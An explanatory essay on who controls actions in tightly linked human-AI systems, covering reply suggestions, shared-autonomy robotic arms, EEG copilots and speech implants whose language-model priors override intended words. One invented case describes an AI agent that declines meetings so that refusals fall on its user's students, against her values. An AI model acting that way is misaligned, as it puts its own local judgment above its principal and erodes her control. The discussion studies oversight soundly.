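# Who is in control when a person and an AI system are tightly linked

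## What does it mean for the person or the AI to be in control?

A tightly coupled system is a person and a machine that exchange signals so continuously that their contributions to an action are hard to separate. Engineers link the two through implants, wearable devices or software. One kind of implant, a brain-computer interface (BCI), records brain activity and turns it into commands or words, so that a paralysed person can move a robotic arm or spell out a sentence. Another, deep brain stimulation (DBS), sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat a condition such as Parkinson's disease. Wearable devices include powered exoskeletons that help patients walk after surgery and electrodes on the skin that make a muscle contract. The most common link is software that someone uses all day, such as an assistant that drafts messages and sometimes sends them.

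With an ordinary tool, it is fairly obvious who is in control. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) says computing research has traditionally assumed that the user commands and the computer responds. The paper is about devices that openly break this assumption by moving the user's body. A speech implant or a writing assistant breaks it less obviously. The machine has to guess what the person wants, and once its guesses are good enough, it can propose the action itself and leave the person to agree.

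A person linked to an AI system can produce the same output in two ways. She may direct, which means she forms an intention and the machine carries it out, perhaps with small corrections. Or she may ratify, which means she approves a proposal that someone or something else made, without seriously examining it. An observer who sees only the tap on the screen or the movement of the arm cannot tell which happened. The difference matters to a patient who wants to speak in her own words, and to people who hope that merging with AI will keep humans in charge of it.

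### Four tests of control

Control is the power to determine what a system does. Several parties can hold parts of that power at once, so it helps to break the question up:

1. Starting: who starts the action?
2. Dependence: would the result differ if the person's intention differed, and would it differ if the AI's model differed?
3. Stopping: who can notice what is happening and stop it in time?
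4. Rules: who sets the rules by which the system runs, and who can change them or switch them off?

The test of dependence is to imagine changing what the person wants while keeping the AI the same, and then swapping the AI while keeping the person the same. If only the first change alters the result, the person determined it, and if only the second does, the AI determined it, whatever the person felt or clicked. In most real systems both changes make some difference, so one has to ask which features of the result each of them affects.

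### A menu of four replies

Suppose a friend writes to Anna to suggest dinner on Friday. Before Anna has thought about it, the assistant on her phone shows four replies: an acceptance, a friendly refusal, a request to move to Saturday, and a promise to check and write back. Anna taps the refusal, and the phone sends it.

Who started the action depends on whether the action is the drafting or the sending. The assistant began drafting without anyone asking it to, and Anna started the sending.

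The reply clearly depends partly on Anna's intention, because she would have tapped the acceptance if she had wanted to go. But suppose she really wanted to say that money is short this month and that they could cook at home instead. None of the four replies mentions this. Anna is in a hurry, so she taps the refusal, and her friend reads a plain no. A different model might have offered a reply suggesting dinner at home, and Anna might have tapped it. So Anna chose among the four replies, but the AI determined their wording and the range of possible answers.

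Information theory limits how much Anna can contribute with one tap. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. Picking one of four equally likely replies is equivalent to making two such choices, so the tap carries 2 bits. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. The tap carries less if Anna's habits make some replies more likely than others. For example, if she accepts seven times in ten and picks each of the other replies one time in ten, the average is about 1.36 bits. She can also dismiss the menu, but this fifth option raises the maximum only to about 2.3 bits.

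Suppose that the whole refusal runs to twenty words and that each word is as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely words, which is 5 bits. The message then holds 100 bits, of which Anna's tap supplied 2. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a ratio of this kind as a general measure, dividing the information that the person's input shares with the finished text by all the information in the text. With these made-up figures, Anna's share is 2 percent. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, had already used information theory to estimate a human's causal share in what an automated system does. They state that their model assumes full knowledge of how the human and the machine behave, behaviour that stays the same, and no role for time. An assistant in daily use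 fits those assumptions badly, because its maker updates it and its user learns to trust it.

A more basic limit of such measures is that bits count how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how much the choice matters. A patient who says yes or no to an operation supplies at most one bit and the surgeon supplies all the detail, yet the patient has decided whether the operation happens. Anna's 2 bits show that she did not write the message, but she may still have decided the one thing she cared about.

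Anna also holds a veto, because nothing leaves the phone until she taps. How much control this gives her depends on how carefully she reads. If the refusal contains the false statement that she will be away on Friday and she only skims it, she could have stopped the error but did not notice it. A setting that sends the top reply after ten seconds unless she objects would weaken the veto further, because she would have to notice the error within that time.

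The company behind the assistant set the rules. It decided that the assistant would offer four short, polite replies without being asked. Anna may be able to switch the feature off, but she cannot change how it picks the replies. The company can change that overnight for every user.

Anna's tap alone does not show whether she directed the assistant or ratified its suggestion. If she had already decided to refuse when the menu appeared, she directed it, and the assistant only saved her some typing. She ratified the suggestion if the idea of refusing came from the menu and she gave it no further thought.

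### What the machine expects in advance

The assistant could fill its menu because it had a prior, which is a system's estimate of what is likely before it receives the user's current signal. A prior may come from the user's earlier messages, other people's writing, or both.

A tap on a screen is unambiguous, so in Anna's case the prior affected only the options she could choose from. Brain recordings are noisy, so there a prior can also outweigh the choice itself. For example, a paralysed man might answer questions through a BCI that uses his past answers to put the probability of "yes" at 90 percent. This time he means "no", and the recorded signal is four times as likely when he means "no" as when he means "yes". The system combines the two using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 for "yes" by the signal's 1 to 4. The result is 9 to 4 for "yes", or about 69 percent, so a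 device that outputs the likelier answer says "yes".

The man started that action and meant a specific answer, but the prior determined the result. The signal was so weak that the output would have been "yes" whichever answer he intended, so it fails the test of dependence on his intention. Using a prior is not a design error, because an accurate one corrects more mistakes than it introduces when the signal is poor. A prior learned from the man's own answers also reflects him, though only as he was when he gave them.

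### Meaningful human control

Philosophers developed an account of control over such machines in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but many noticed that nobody had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from the point that a human can be "in the loop" and still control very little. For example, someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light goes on is a cause of what follows, but has neither the information nor the options to influence it.

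Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their extension lets the process include machines and gives two necessary conditions for human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. "Respond" has a strict sense here, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: if the reasons or the facts had been different, the behaviour would have been different too. One illustration is an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures,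 so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its long run of correct results had concealed this. By the same reasoning, a user who has accepted every suggestion so far has little evidence that the assistant would follow her if she changed her mind.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and the same person must be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overrate the weapon. None of them meets the condition. Something similar happens in an office when the engineers know that an AI assistant sometimes invents dates, but the employee who will have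 to apologise for a wrong date does not.

Tracking is close to the test of dependence, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system must follow. In their view, a system can be under meaningful human control while ignoring its operator, as long as it follows other humans along the chain, such as designers or legislators. This makes sense for a car that must obey traffic law against the driver's wishes. But by the same standard, the assistant on Anna's phone would count as under human control because it faithfully serves the company's product team. To find out whether Anna herself is in control, we have to apply the test to her specifically.

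Tracing is relevant to stopping and to rules because its purpose is to have people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not only someone to blame afterwards. But the person who understands the assistant may not be the one who can change or stop it. An engineer who has left the company may understand it perfectly and be unable to change its code, while a user with an off switch may understand nothing about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has no counterpart to starting, because they hold that a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens. Starting is probably the least informative of the four tests when taken alone.

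One case they discuss resembles the reply menu. A captain tells a man called Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, and says that if he refuses, all of them will be shot. Jim makes the selection, but the responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. Far less is at stake in replying to a dinner invitation, but there too one party picks from options that another has set.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argued that a system should track the reasons that really do favour an action, whether or not they move anybody. He acknowledged a difficulty with this view. On some moral theories such reasons are the same for everyone, so a system that tracks them follows nobody in particular, and tracking no longer shows who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons attach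 to a role. For example, the duty to look after a group of students belongs to their supervisor. The test of dependence avoids the difficulty more simply, because it concerns what the person actually intends, good or bad. It can therefore show who determined a result, but not whether the result was right.

### Levels and degrees

The person and the AI may control different levels of the same action: the goal, the plan and the movement. A man who drives a wheelchair through a BCI may command each turn, or he may select "bathroom" and let the machine choose the route and drive. If he selects only the destination, he controls the goal fully and the movement hardly at all. He may well prefer this, since steering by brain signals is tiring. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026), a paper on how animals and robots gather information, makes a similar distinction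 between authority over a process and its execution. The two are separate when a person operates a robot from a distance.

Control of the small steps does not guarantee control of the goal. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings, each time for a sound local reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She is committed to mentoring and would reject that pattern if she saw it. Baum and colleagues describe this as a failure to track distal reasons (plans, values, the duties of a role) by a system that tracks proximal reasons, those closest to the single act, quite well. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It shows a weakness in counting approvals, because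 the leader could have approved each refusal and still lost control of their combined effect. Their remedy is for her to set rules before the agent starts, covering its purposes, its limits and when to hand a matter back to her, and then to inspect what it did and revise the rules.

Within any one level, control comes in degrees, and the degree can change from minute to minute. An exoskeleton may take over more of a patient's step when she falters and less when she recovers. Mueller and colleagues conclude from earlier research on automation that control is "neither binary nor fixed". Saying that either the person or the machine controls a whole device will usually be too crude.

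### Feeling in control, and being liable

The sense of agency is the feeling or judgement that one is causing an action. It can be mistaken. In one experiment, people reported control over a virtual hand that was not connected to their brain signals. Evidence that people feel in control is therefore not enough to show that they are. Some researchers collect evidence of both. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used measures of behaviour and drivers' own reports to compare a car that the driver and automation steer together with one that they take turns steering.

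Legal responsibility is also a separate matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability require only a causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court may therefore hold someone liable who had little control over what happened. Baum and colleagues defend a similar view of moral responsibility, arguing that people who deploy AI agents must answer for what the agents do, even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

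With implants, the law must first settle whether the user acted at all. Criminal codes commonly define an act as a willed bodily movement, and a person who moves a robotic arm by thought may not move a muscle. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking is Doing*, want lawmakers to broaden the definition and generally treat actions through a brain-computer interface like any others. That would establish that the user acted, but how much of the movement came from the user and how much from the machine is an engineering question.

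## How does a brain-controlled device divide a movement between the user and the machine?

Engineers usually divide a movement through shared autonomy, in which the user's commands and the machine's own plan jointly determine what the device does. People need the help because a robotic arm is hard to steer even with a healthy hand. An arm that positions and tilts a fork can move in six independent ways, but a typical assistive joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep switching which two it controls. Someone who steers through a brain-computer interface (BCI) also has to cope with noisy signals. Several of the most informative experiments used joysticks instead of BCIs, so the researchers knew exactly what the user had commanded.

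### From a noisy command to a movement

Suppose a paralysed woman steers a robotic hand through a BCI. A cup stands to the right of the hand and a bottle stands straight ahead, and she wants the cup. The system repeats four steps many times a second.

The device first decodes the user's brain activity into a command, in this case a direction and a speed. The decoder makes mistakes, so it sometimes outputs "forward" when the user intends to move right.

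Then it infers her goal. A camera has located the cup and the bottle, and the system computes the probability that she wants each one. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) do this by assuming that people move fairly efficiently towards what they want. A command is then evidence for whichever object it leads to most directly, and the system uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each command.

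Suppose "right" is three times as likely if she wants the cup as if she wants the bottle, and "forward" is three times as likely if she wants the bottle as if she wants the cup. If the odds start even, two decoded "rights" make them 9 to 1 for the cup, a probability of 90 percent. If the decoder then misreads her third command as "forward", the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

Javdani and colleagues compute the probability of each goal only from the user's own commands, because counting movements that the machine had caused would reinforce the system's existing guesses. The hand would drift towards the bottle, the drift would make the bottle look likelier, and the machine would push harder. They acknowledge that their model is still simplified, since it assumes that the user does not adapt her steering to the help she gets.

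In the third step, the system computes what the machine would do on its own. The simplest plan is a straight line to the most likely target.

The last step is arbitration, the rule by which the system combines or chooses between the user's command and the machine's. The most common rule is a weighted average, known as blending:

output = α × machine + (1 − α) × user

Here α is the machine share, from 0 (user only) to 1 (machine only). Many systems raise α as they become more confident about the goal. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, who in 2013 showed that many older methods are special cases of blending, measured confidence in their experiments by distance:

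confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

In this formula, d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target, and D is the distance beyond which the machine gives no help. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0 at 40 cm, 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. The simplest design uses this value directly as α. The value is a crude estimate of confidence because it depends on where the hand is, and would be just as high near an object the user did not want.

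Now suppose that the woman's decoded command is "right" and the machine's is "forward", both at the same speed. At α = 0.5 the hand moves diagonally, 45° off her command. At α = 0.8 the output is four parts forward to one part right, which is about 76° off. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, call this the disagreement angle, the angle between the command that the user gives and the one that the device executes. When the two commands are at right angles and equally fast, its tangent is α/(1 − α). Commands that directly oppose each other behave differently:

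| α | Commands at right angles: disagreement angle | Commands directly opposed: resulting motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | the user's way, full speed |
| 0.25 | 18° | the user's way, half speed |
| 0.5 | 45° | none |
| 0.8 | 76° | the machine's way, 60% of full speed |
| 1 | 90° | the machine's way, full speed |

At a single instant, α is roughly the machine's share of control. In the test of dependence at α = 0.8, the hand's heading would change by only 28° if the woman reversed her command from right to left while the machine's stayed the same. It would change by 152° if the machine's command went from forward to backward while hers stayed the same.

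Reading α as the machine's share of control doesn't work over a whole movement. When both commands point the same way, α makes no difference. The machine's command also depends on the goal, which the system inferred from the user's earlier commands. If the machine identifies the cup from her first second of steering and then takes over completely, α is 1 for most of the movement, even though she determined where the hand went. So α describes who controls the movement, but finding out who controls the goal requires looking at how the system inferred it.

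### When the inferred goal is wrong

Suppose decoding errors have carried the hand to 10 cm from the bottle, and the system now treats the bottle as the goal. With D at 40 cm, α is 0.75. When the woman commands "right", towards the cup, the hand moves mostly towards the bottle, 72° away from the direction she commanded. She then commands "back" as hard as she can, but the hand keeps moving forward at half speed, and her command counts for less as the hand nears the bottle. With this rule and equal speeds, she cannot back away from a wrongly inferred goal once the hand is within half of D, here 20 cm, unless the inference changes.

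The system's guess will usually change, because every "right" or "back" lowers the probability of the bottle, but it may not change before the hand arrives. A noisy decoder slows the correction, because the system has to give each command less weight. A strong prior slows it too, for example if the system has learned that she nearly always reaches for the bottle at this time of day. She can correct a wrong guess sooner if she can see what it is. Some researchers have had robots exaggerate their movements to show their goal, and observers then recognised it faster and more accurately.

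Blending the user's command with the machine's can fail even when both are right. If the user steers left around a post and the machine steers right, the average of the two goes straight into the post. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) lists this as one of blending's two main drawbacks, since the method combines two decisions without checking the result. The paper also describes blending as one of the most widely used methods, because it is simple, needs little computation and often works. By 2017, Muelling and colleagues had already applied it to robotic arms that people steered through brain implants.

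### Other arbitration rules

The other drawback of blending is that it waits. On a crowded table, the system may not be able to pick out a single goal until the hand has almost reached it, so the user does most of the work alone. The alternative that Javdani and colleagues propose is to help with all the likely goals at once. Their system prefers the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ p(goal) × (cost of that action if this is the goal)

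Suppose the cup and the bottle stand close together at the far end of the table, and there is a 60 percent probability that the woman wants the cup. Moving forward saves one second whichever object she wants. Swinging towards the cup saves a second if she wants the cup but loses one if she wants the bottle, so the expected saving is only 0.2 seconds. The machine therefore moves forward straight away and delays choosing between the objects until her commands have settled it. The quantity the machine minimizes also includes a penalty for departing from her commands, so they restrain the machine as well as providing evidence of her goal.

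Under this rule, the hand can start moving before the user has done anything. If we judge control by who starts the movement, the machine has gained some control that blending left to the user, although she still chooses the goal.

Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed interventional assistance, in which the machine intervenes only when its action is expected to be better than the user's. In the blending rule, this means α is 0 most of the time. The designers decide what counts as better. If they reward the machine for reaching targets quickly, it may intervene when a woman is moving a cup slowly because it is full of hot tea.

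A third option is to limit α. As the table shows, any cap below 0.5 guarantees that a user who pushes directly against the machine at equal speed will win, so she can always back away from the bottle. But the cap also limits how much the machine can correct. With a cap of 0.4, at least 60 percent of every decoding error reaches the hand. A designer can avoid this limit by letting α rise freely and giving the user an override that sets it to zero. A joystick user can trigger the override with a button, but a person whose only channel is a noisy BCI has to send it through the same decoder whose errors made the machine's help necessary.

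### Faster, but with less felt control

Javdani and colleagues first compared their method, which helped towards all goals, with blending in a small grasping study. Ten people, all with some experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robotic arm. With Javdani's method, they finished faster and moved the joysticks less, and they noticed that they were faster. Yet they agreed more strongly that they "felt in control" when using blending, and they leaned towards preferring it, though the preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

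The recordings show that people used the same method in opposite ways. Some who liked it let the machine make most of the movement and only nudged it towards the right object. One of them never gave any input along one of the three axes, because the machine was already moving correctly there. Others, who preferred blending, often pushed against the machine. Consistent with this, people's ratings of the two methods differed less on whether the robot "did what I wanted" than on how much control they felt they had. For some people, the machine apparently made the movement they wanted, but they didn't feel that they had made it themselves.

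The 2017 paper added a harder task with more options. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Participants used a commercial assistive arm to move a fork over one of three bites of food on a plate, and the robot then speared and served the bite automatically. Everyone tried four methods: direct control, blending, help towards all goals, and full autonomy.

Full autonomy was clearly the fastest. Users felt less in control with each increase in automation, from direct control to blending, then to help towards all goals, and finally to full autonomy, and each difference was significant. Yet they ranked help towards all goals above blending, even though it made them feel less in control. This was the reverse of the tendency in the grasping study. Blending hardly helped here because the predictor's confidence in the goal was too low 69 percent of the time, and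 it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the required level. By then the users had already done the hard part, turning the fork to point down.

Full autonomy did very well on time and effort but completely fails the test of dependence, because the robot had no information about which bite the user wanted. Under the other three methods, participants said aloud which bite they were after, and a trial succeeded if they got it. Under full autonomy the algorithm chose the bite, so a success meant only that the fork speared the bite the algorithm had chosen. If participants' preferences were spread evenly over the three bites, a choice made without regard to them would be right a third of the time. One participant called full autonomy the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

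Even on that generous definition, full autonomy succeeded no more often than help towards all goals, which had a slightly higher average success rate. The camera's estimate of a bite's position was sometimes slightly off. Users could correct this by hand, but not always, because once the assisting robot was near a bite, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong position against the user's steering. This is the bottle problem above on a scale of centimetres or less. The machine had the right goal but the wrong location for it, and the system treated the user's correction as something to compensate for. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such a struggle and reducing the assistance.

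Able-bodied volunteers can feed themselves without the arm, so their preferences may not carry over to people who need it. The little evidence from such people suggests similar preferences. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used either manual control or full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

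### Who sets the dial?

In these studies the designers fixed the arbitration rule, and participants could not change it. Collier and colleagues instead gave 24 participants a dial for α, the weight that divides control between the user and the machine. Participants used a joystick to steer a robotic arm to a position in front of an object, while the machine blended in a straight-line path to that position. The machine shared control only of the arm's direction. The joystick set the speed, so at any dial setting the user could start the arm by pushing the joystick and stop it by letting go.

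In the first part, the researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and did not tell participants the value. After each trial, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As α rose, participants reported feeling less in control, and paths became shorter and more direct. Trials in which participants felt more in control therefore tended to have longer paths (a correlation of 0.52).

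The researchers in this study gave the system the goal in advance, so it did not have to infer it. Participants felt less in control even though the machine was always moving toward the right target. Better goal inference alone would therefore not remove that effect.

As expected, the disagreement angle was larger in trials where people felt less in control. Collier and colleagues propose using it to monitor the sense of agency while a device is running, which no existing method did as far as they knew. Their proposal rests on the theory that people feel in control when the outcome of an action matches what they expected. The evidence for it is suggestive at best, because raising α lowers felt control and also makes the angle larger whenever the two commands differ. Felt control and the angle would therefore be correlated even if people never noticed the angle itself. A small angle is also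 ambiguous, since it can mean that the machine is following the user or that the user is following the machine. In the grasping study, the user who let the machine handle a whole axis produced little disagreement there because he or she had stopped commanding any movement along it.

In the second part, participants could turn the dial whenever they liked, including before a trial began. Each participant made eight grasps in total, reaching for either a tall bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter. The dial always started at α = 0.5. The average α was at or close to 0.5 in 53.6 percent of the 192 trials, around 1 in about a fifth, and exactly 0 in fewer than one in twenty. In two thirds of the trials, participants did not touch the dial during the movement.

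The cluster may not reflect a preference for an even split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased participants, and that turning a dial while steering was probably too much effort for many. Nobody ran the same trials with the dial starting at 0.2 or 0.8, which would show whether participants preferred an even split or just left the dial near where it started. If the cluster moved with the starting value, the person who chose the default would have determined α in about half of the trials, even though the user could change it.

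Still, some people use such a setting when they have it. In 15.6 percent of the trials, participants changed α during the movement by enough to notice (somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 in this study). Collier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which users customised the arbitration rule and settled on versions that performed worse than the optimal one, even after trying it. Designers may set α to minimise time or path length, but users do not always put those first.

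### A copilot for brain signals

The case for giving the machine a large share of the movement is stronger with brain signals, because the user's command is so unreliable. Kao's group tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a 2024 preprint by Lee, Lee and colleagues, describes the experiments. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

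Four people took part, three with no impairment and one with a spinal cord injury that left him unable to move his legs. His injury is not the kind that makes people need a robotic arm. To steer, he attempted to move his left leg for "left", his right leg for "right" and both legs for "up", and kept still for "down". A neural network extracted patterns from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, turned them into a smooth velocity. The filter kept adapting to the user's most recent signals.

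EEG also picks up eye movements, and people look at the target they are trying to reach, so a decoder that seems to read brain activity could actually be following the eyes. Lee and colleagues trained their decoder on a task in which the direction of a person's gaze did not indicate which movement they were attempting. For example, the words "left leg" might appear at the upper right of the screen, and the user would move the cursor there by attempting to move their left leg. Afterwards, the researchers could not recover the target's position from the network's output at better than chance. This is good evidence that the command came from the user's attempted movement rather than their eye movements.

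In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold the cursor there for half a second. An AI copilot received the decoded velocities and the cursor's positions, estimated a probability for each target, and pulled the cursor towards the targets in proportion to those probabilities. It did this continuously, so the user and the copilot never handed control to each other. The researchers had trained it in simulation by rewarding movement towards the correct target.

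The 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites published figures showing that the copilot raised the paralysed participant's hit rate 3.9-fold and the other participants' 2.1-fold. (The preprint had given 4.3 and 2.3.) In the preprint, the time until the cursor first touched the target did not improve significantly, but the median time from that first touch to a successful hold fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. The participants could already reach the target with their own decoded commands, and the machine mainly kept the cursor from sliding off.

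The robotic arm had a simpler copilot. It used a camera to find four blocks and four crosses on a table. When the gripper came within 2.54 cm of a block, the copilot picked the block up, and when the gripper came within the same distance of a cross, the copilot put the block down. The user steered the arm but gave no command to grasp. In the comparison without the copilot, the user had to hold the arm still over a block to trigger the grasp.

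According to the published supplement, the paralysed participant moved one block to one cross in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63. In a longer task, the paralysed participant had to move all four blocks in a given order and could correct mistakes along the way. With the copilot, he ended with 93 percent of the blocks in the right place, and a typical run took about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete the arm task without AI.

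Neither the results in the preprint nor the supplement includes a run in which the copilot worked alone or received random signals in place of a user's, so they don't show how much the copilot could have done without the user. This matters because a trial in the cursor task counted as a failure only if 24 seconds passed without a hit, and there was no penalty for visiting wrong targets first. A program that visited all eight positions and paused at each would score some hits without any user.

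Indirect evidence suggests that the user's intention guided the movements. The cursor took straighter paths to the correct target with the copilot than without it. The copilot's only information about which of the eight targets was correct came from the user's decoded signal, so the straight paths mean that the signal indicated the target. Each choice among eight targets carries 3 bits of information, which came from the user. For the arm, the results can be compared with chance. An arm that picked up one of the four blocks at random and dropped it on one of the four crosses at random would get both right on average once in 16 attempts, or twice in 32. The paralysed participant succeeded in 10 of 32. His intention clearly affected the result, but he failed in more than two thirds of the attempts, and in those the copilot may well have gripped or placed a block that he did not intend.

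The supplement documents one case where the copilot's rule caused errors. On the paralysed participant's first four runs of the longer task, the copilot acted on the direction of movement as well as distance. Twice the arm failed to release a block over a cross it had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. The later runs used distance only. With that change, the same steering by the same user would have produced a different result.

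These gains also come from people whose signals were fairly easy to decode. The researchers tested two more paraplegic volunteers for a day but did not continue with them because their attempted leg movements produced too weak a signal. The researchers note that other mental tasks might have worked for those two. For someone with signals that weak, a copilot would have to contribute more and would have less information for inferring the goal.

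Observers disagreed about what this means for the user's control. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, thought that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". He stressed, however, that the study had a single patient and did not simulate everyday activities. The neurologist Mark Cook worried that a copilot could override its user. The straight cursor paths support Fernández on the choice of target. But the experiment could hardly have detected the problem Cook feared, because the researchers assigned every target, so participants had no reason to change their minds halfway or to want something that was not on the copilot's list.

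Lee and colleagues had already conceded in the preprint that shared autonomy may reduce the user's autonomy, frustrate people and even make them perform worse. They proposed interventional assistance, which would limit how often the copilot acts, but a user who disagrees with an intervention still needs a way to stop it. The joystick users in Collier's study could let go, but the paralysed participant could not stop the cursor by keeping still, because that was his command for "down".

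## Who writes the words that a speech implant produces?

A speech neuroprosthesis is a BCI that turns attempted or imagined speech into text or a synthetic voice. Like the robotic arm whose user wanted either the cup or the bottle, it has to infer what the person wants from a noisy signal, but the options include almost every sentence in English instead of two objects. Brain activity alone often isn't enough to identify the right sentence, so most of these systems add a language model, a program that estimates how likely each sequence of words is. The words these systems produce therefore depend on both the person and the language model.

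### From brain activity to a sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that one paralysed man used at home for nearly two years. Electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles record activity while he tries to talk. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recording into a probability for each phoneme, the basic sounds that make up words. A first language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit these probabilities and resemble ordinary English. Its best guess appears on the screen while he is still speaking.

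When he stops, the system goes over the whole sentence again. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the study, it lists the 100 most likely word sequences, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, rescores them. The sequence with the best score replaces the text on the screen. With the newest decoder, this final pass took a median of 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the language models.

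By Bayes' rule, a sentence's score combines its fit to the neural signal with its prior probability:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability of recording this brain activity if the person was attempting that sentence. The second is the prior, which here comes from the language model.

Suppose a man wants his care partner to invite a friend called Dov. He tries to say "Ask Dov to come", and the system compares it with "Ask Dave to come", which differs by one vowel. The signal favours "Dov" by 3 to 1, but Dave is a much more common name, so the prior favours "Dave" by 10 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 10 to 3 for "Dave", or about 77 percent, and the system prints "Ask Dave to come". With an even prior, it would have printed the right name with 75 percent confidence.

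The prior is most likely to override an unlikely sentence when that sentence sounds almost like a likely one. If the prior were 10 to 1 against the man's sentence and each differing sound independently favoured it by 3 to 1, two such sounds would favour it by 9 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the prior. Three would favour it by 27 to 1, which is enough.

Engineers who build speech recognisers also commonly weight the prior by raising it to some power. At a power of 1, the man gets "Dave". At a power of 0.4, the prior odds shrink from 10 to about 2.5, the signal outweighs them, and he gets "Dov". His brain activity is identical in both cases. By the test of rules, whoever chooses the power has some control over what he says, and he may not know the setting exists.

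A word outside the implant's vocabulary has a prior probability of zero, so the implant can't produce it, however clear the signal is. Some names are missing from the vocabulary, and the designers have to provide another way to produce them, such as spelling.

### Who loses most from the prior?

The rule implies that the prior will cause more errors for some speakers than for others. People who have unusual names, or whose friends do, will see more common names appear instead. Dialect speakers face two obstacles. Card and colleagues label their training sentences with standard American pronunciations from a dictionary, and a language model trained mostly on standard writing will rate "he don't know" as less likely than "he doesn't know". Surprising remarks are also harder to produce, because the prior by definition gives them a low probability. If someone thanks the nurse every morning and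 one day wants to complain, their brain signals will have to outweigh the higher probability the system gives to thanks.

A filter for bad language can also block rude remarks. The researchers added it to the home system, and the user can switch it on or off. He can also tell the system to stop using recent conversation as context. He controls some of what shapes his sentences, but he has no menu setting that removes the language models' built-in bias toward ordinary English.

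The main studies of this kind of system had one user each, so they can't show how error rates differ between dialects or personalities. The best evidence comes from the home user. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use*, he says that the decoder works much better with more context and tells the researchers to look at his sentences of three words or less. He also suspects that most of his completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". This is one man's impression, but it fits the rule, because the prior favors the usual word over a less common one that may be more exact.

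### How much did the language model contribute?

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes the first speech implant to decode sentences from a large vocabulary. Its user was a woman who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. She tried to say sentences shown on a screen, at 62 words per minute. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. Hers was 23.8 percent with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 9.1 percent with a vocabulary of 50.

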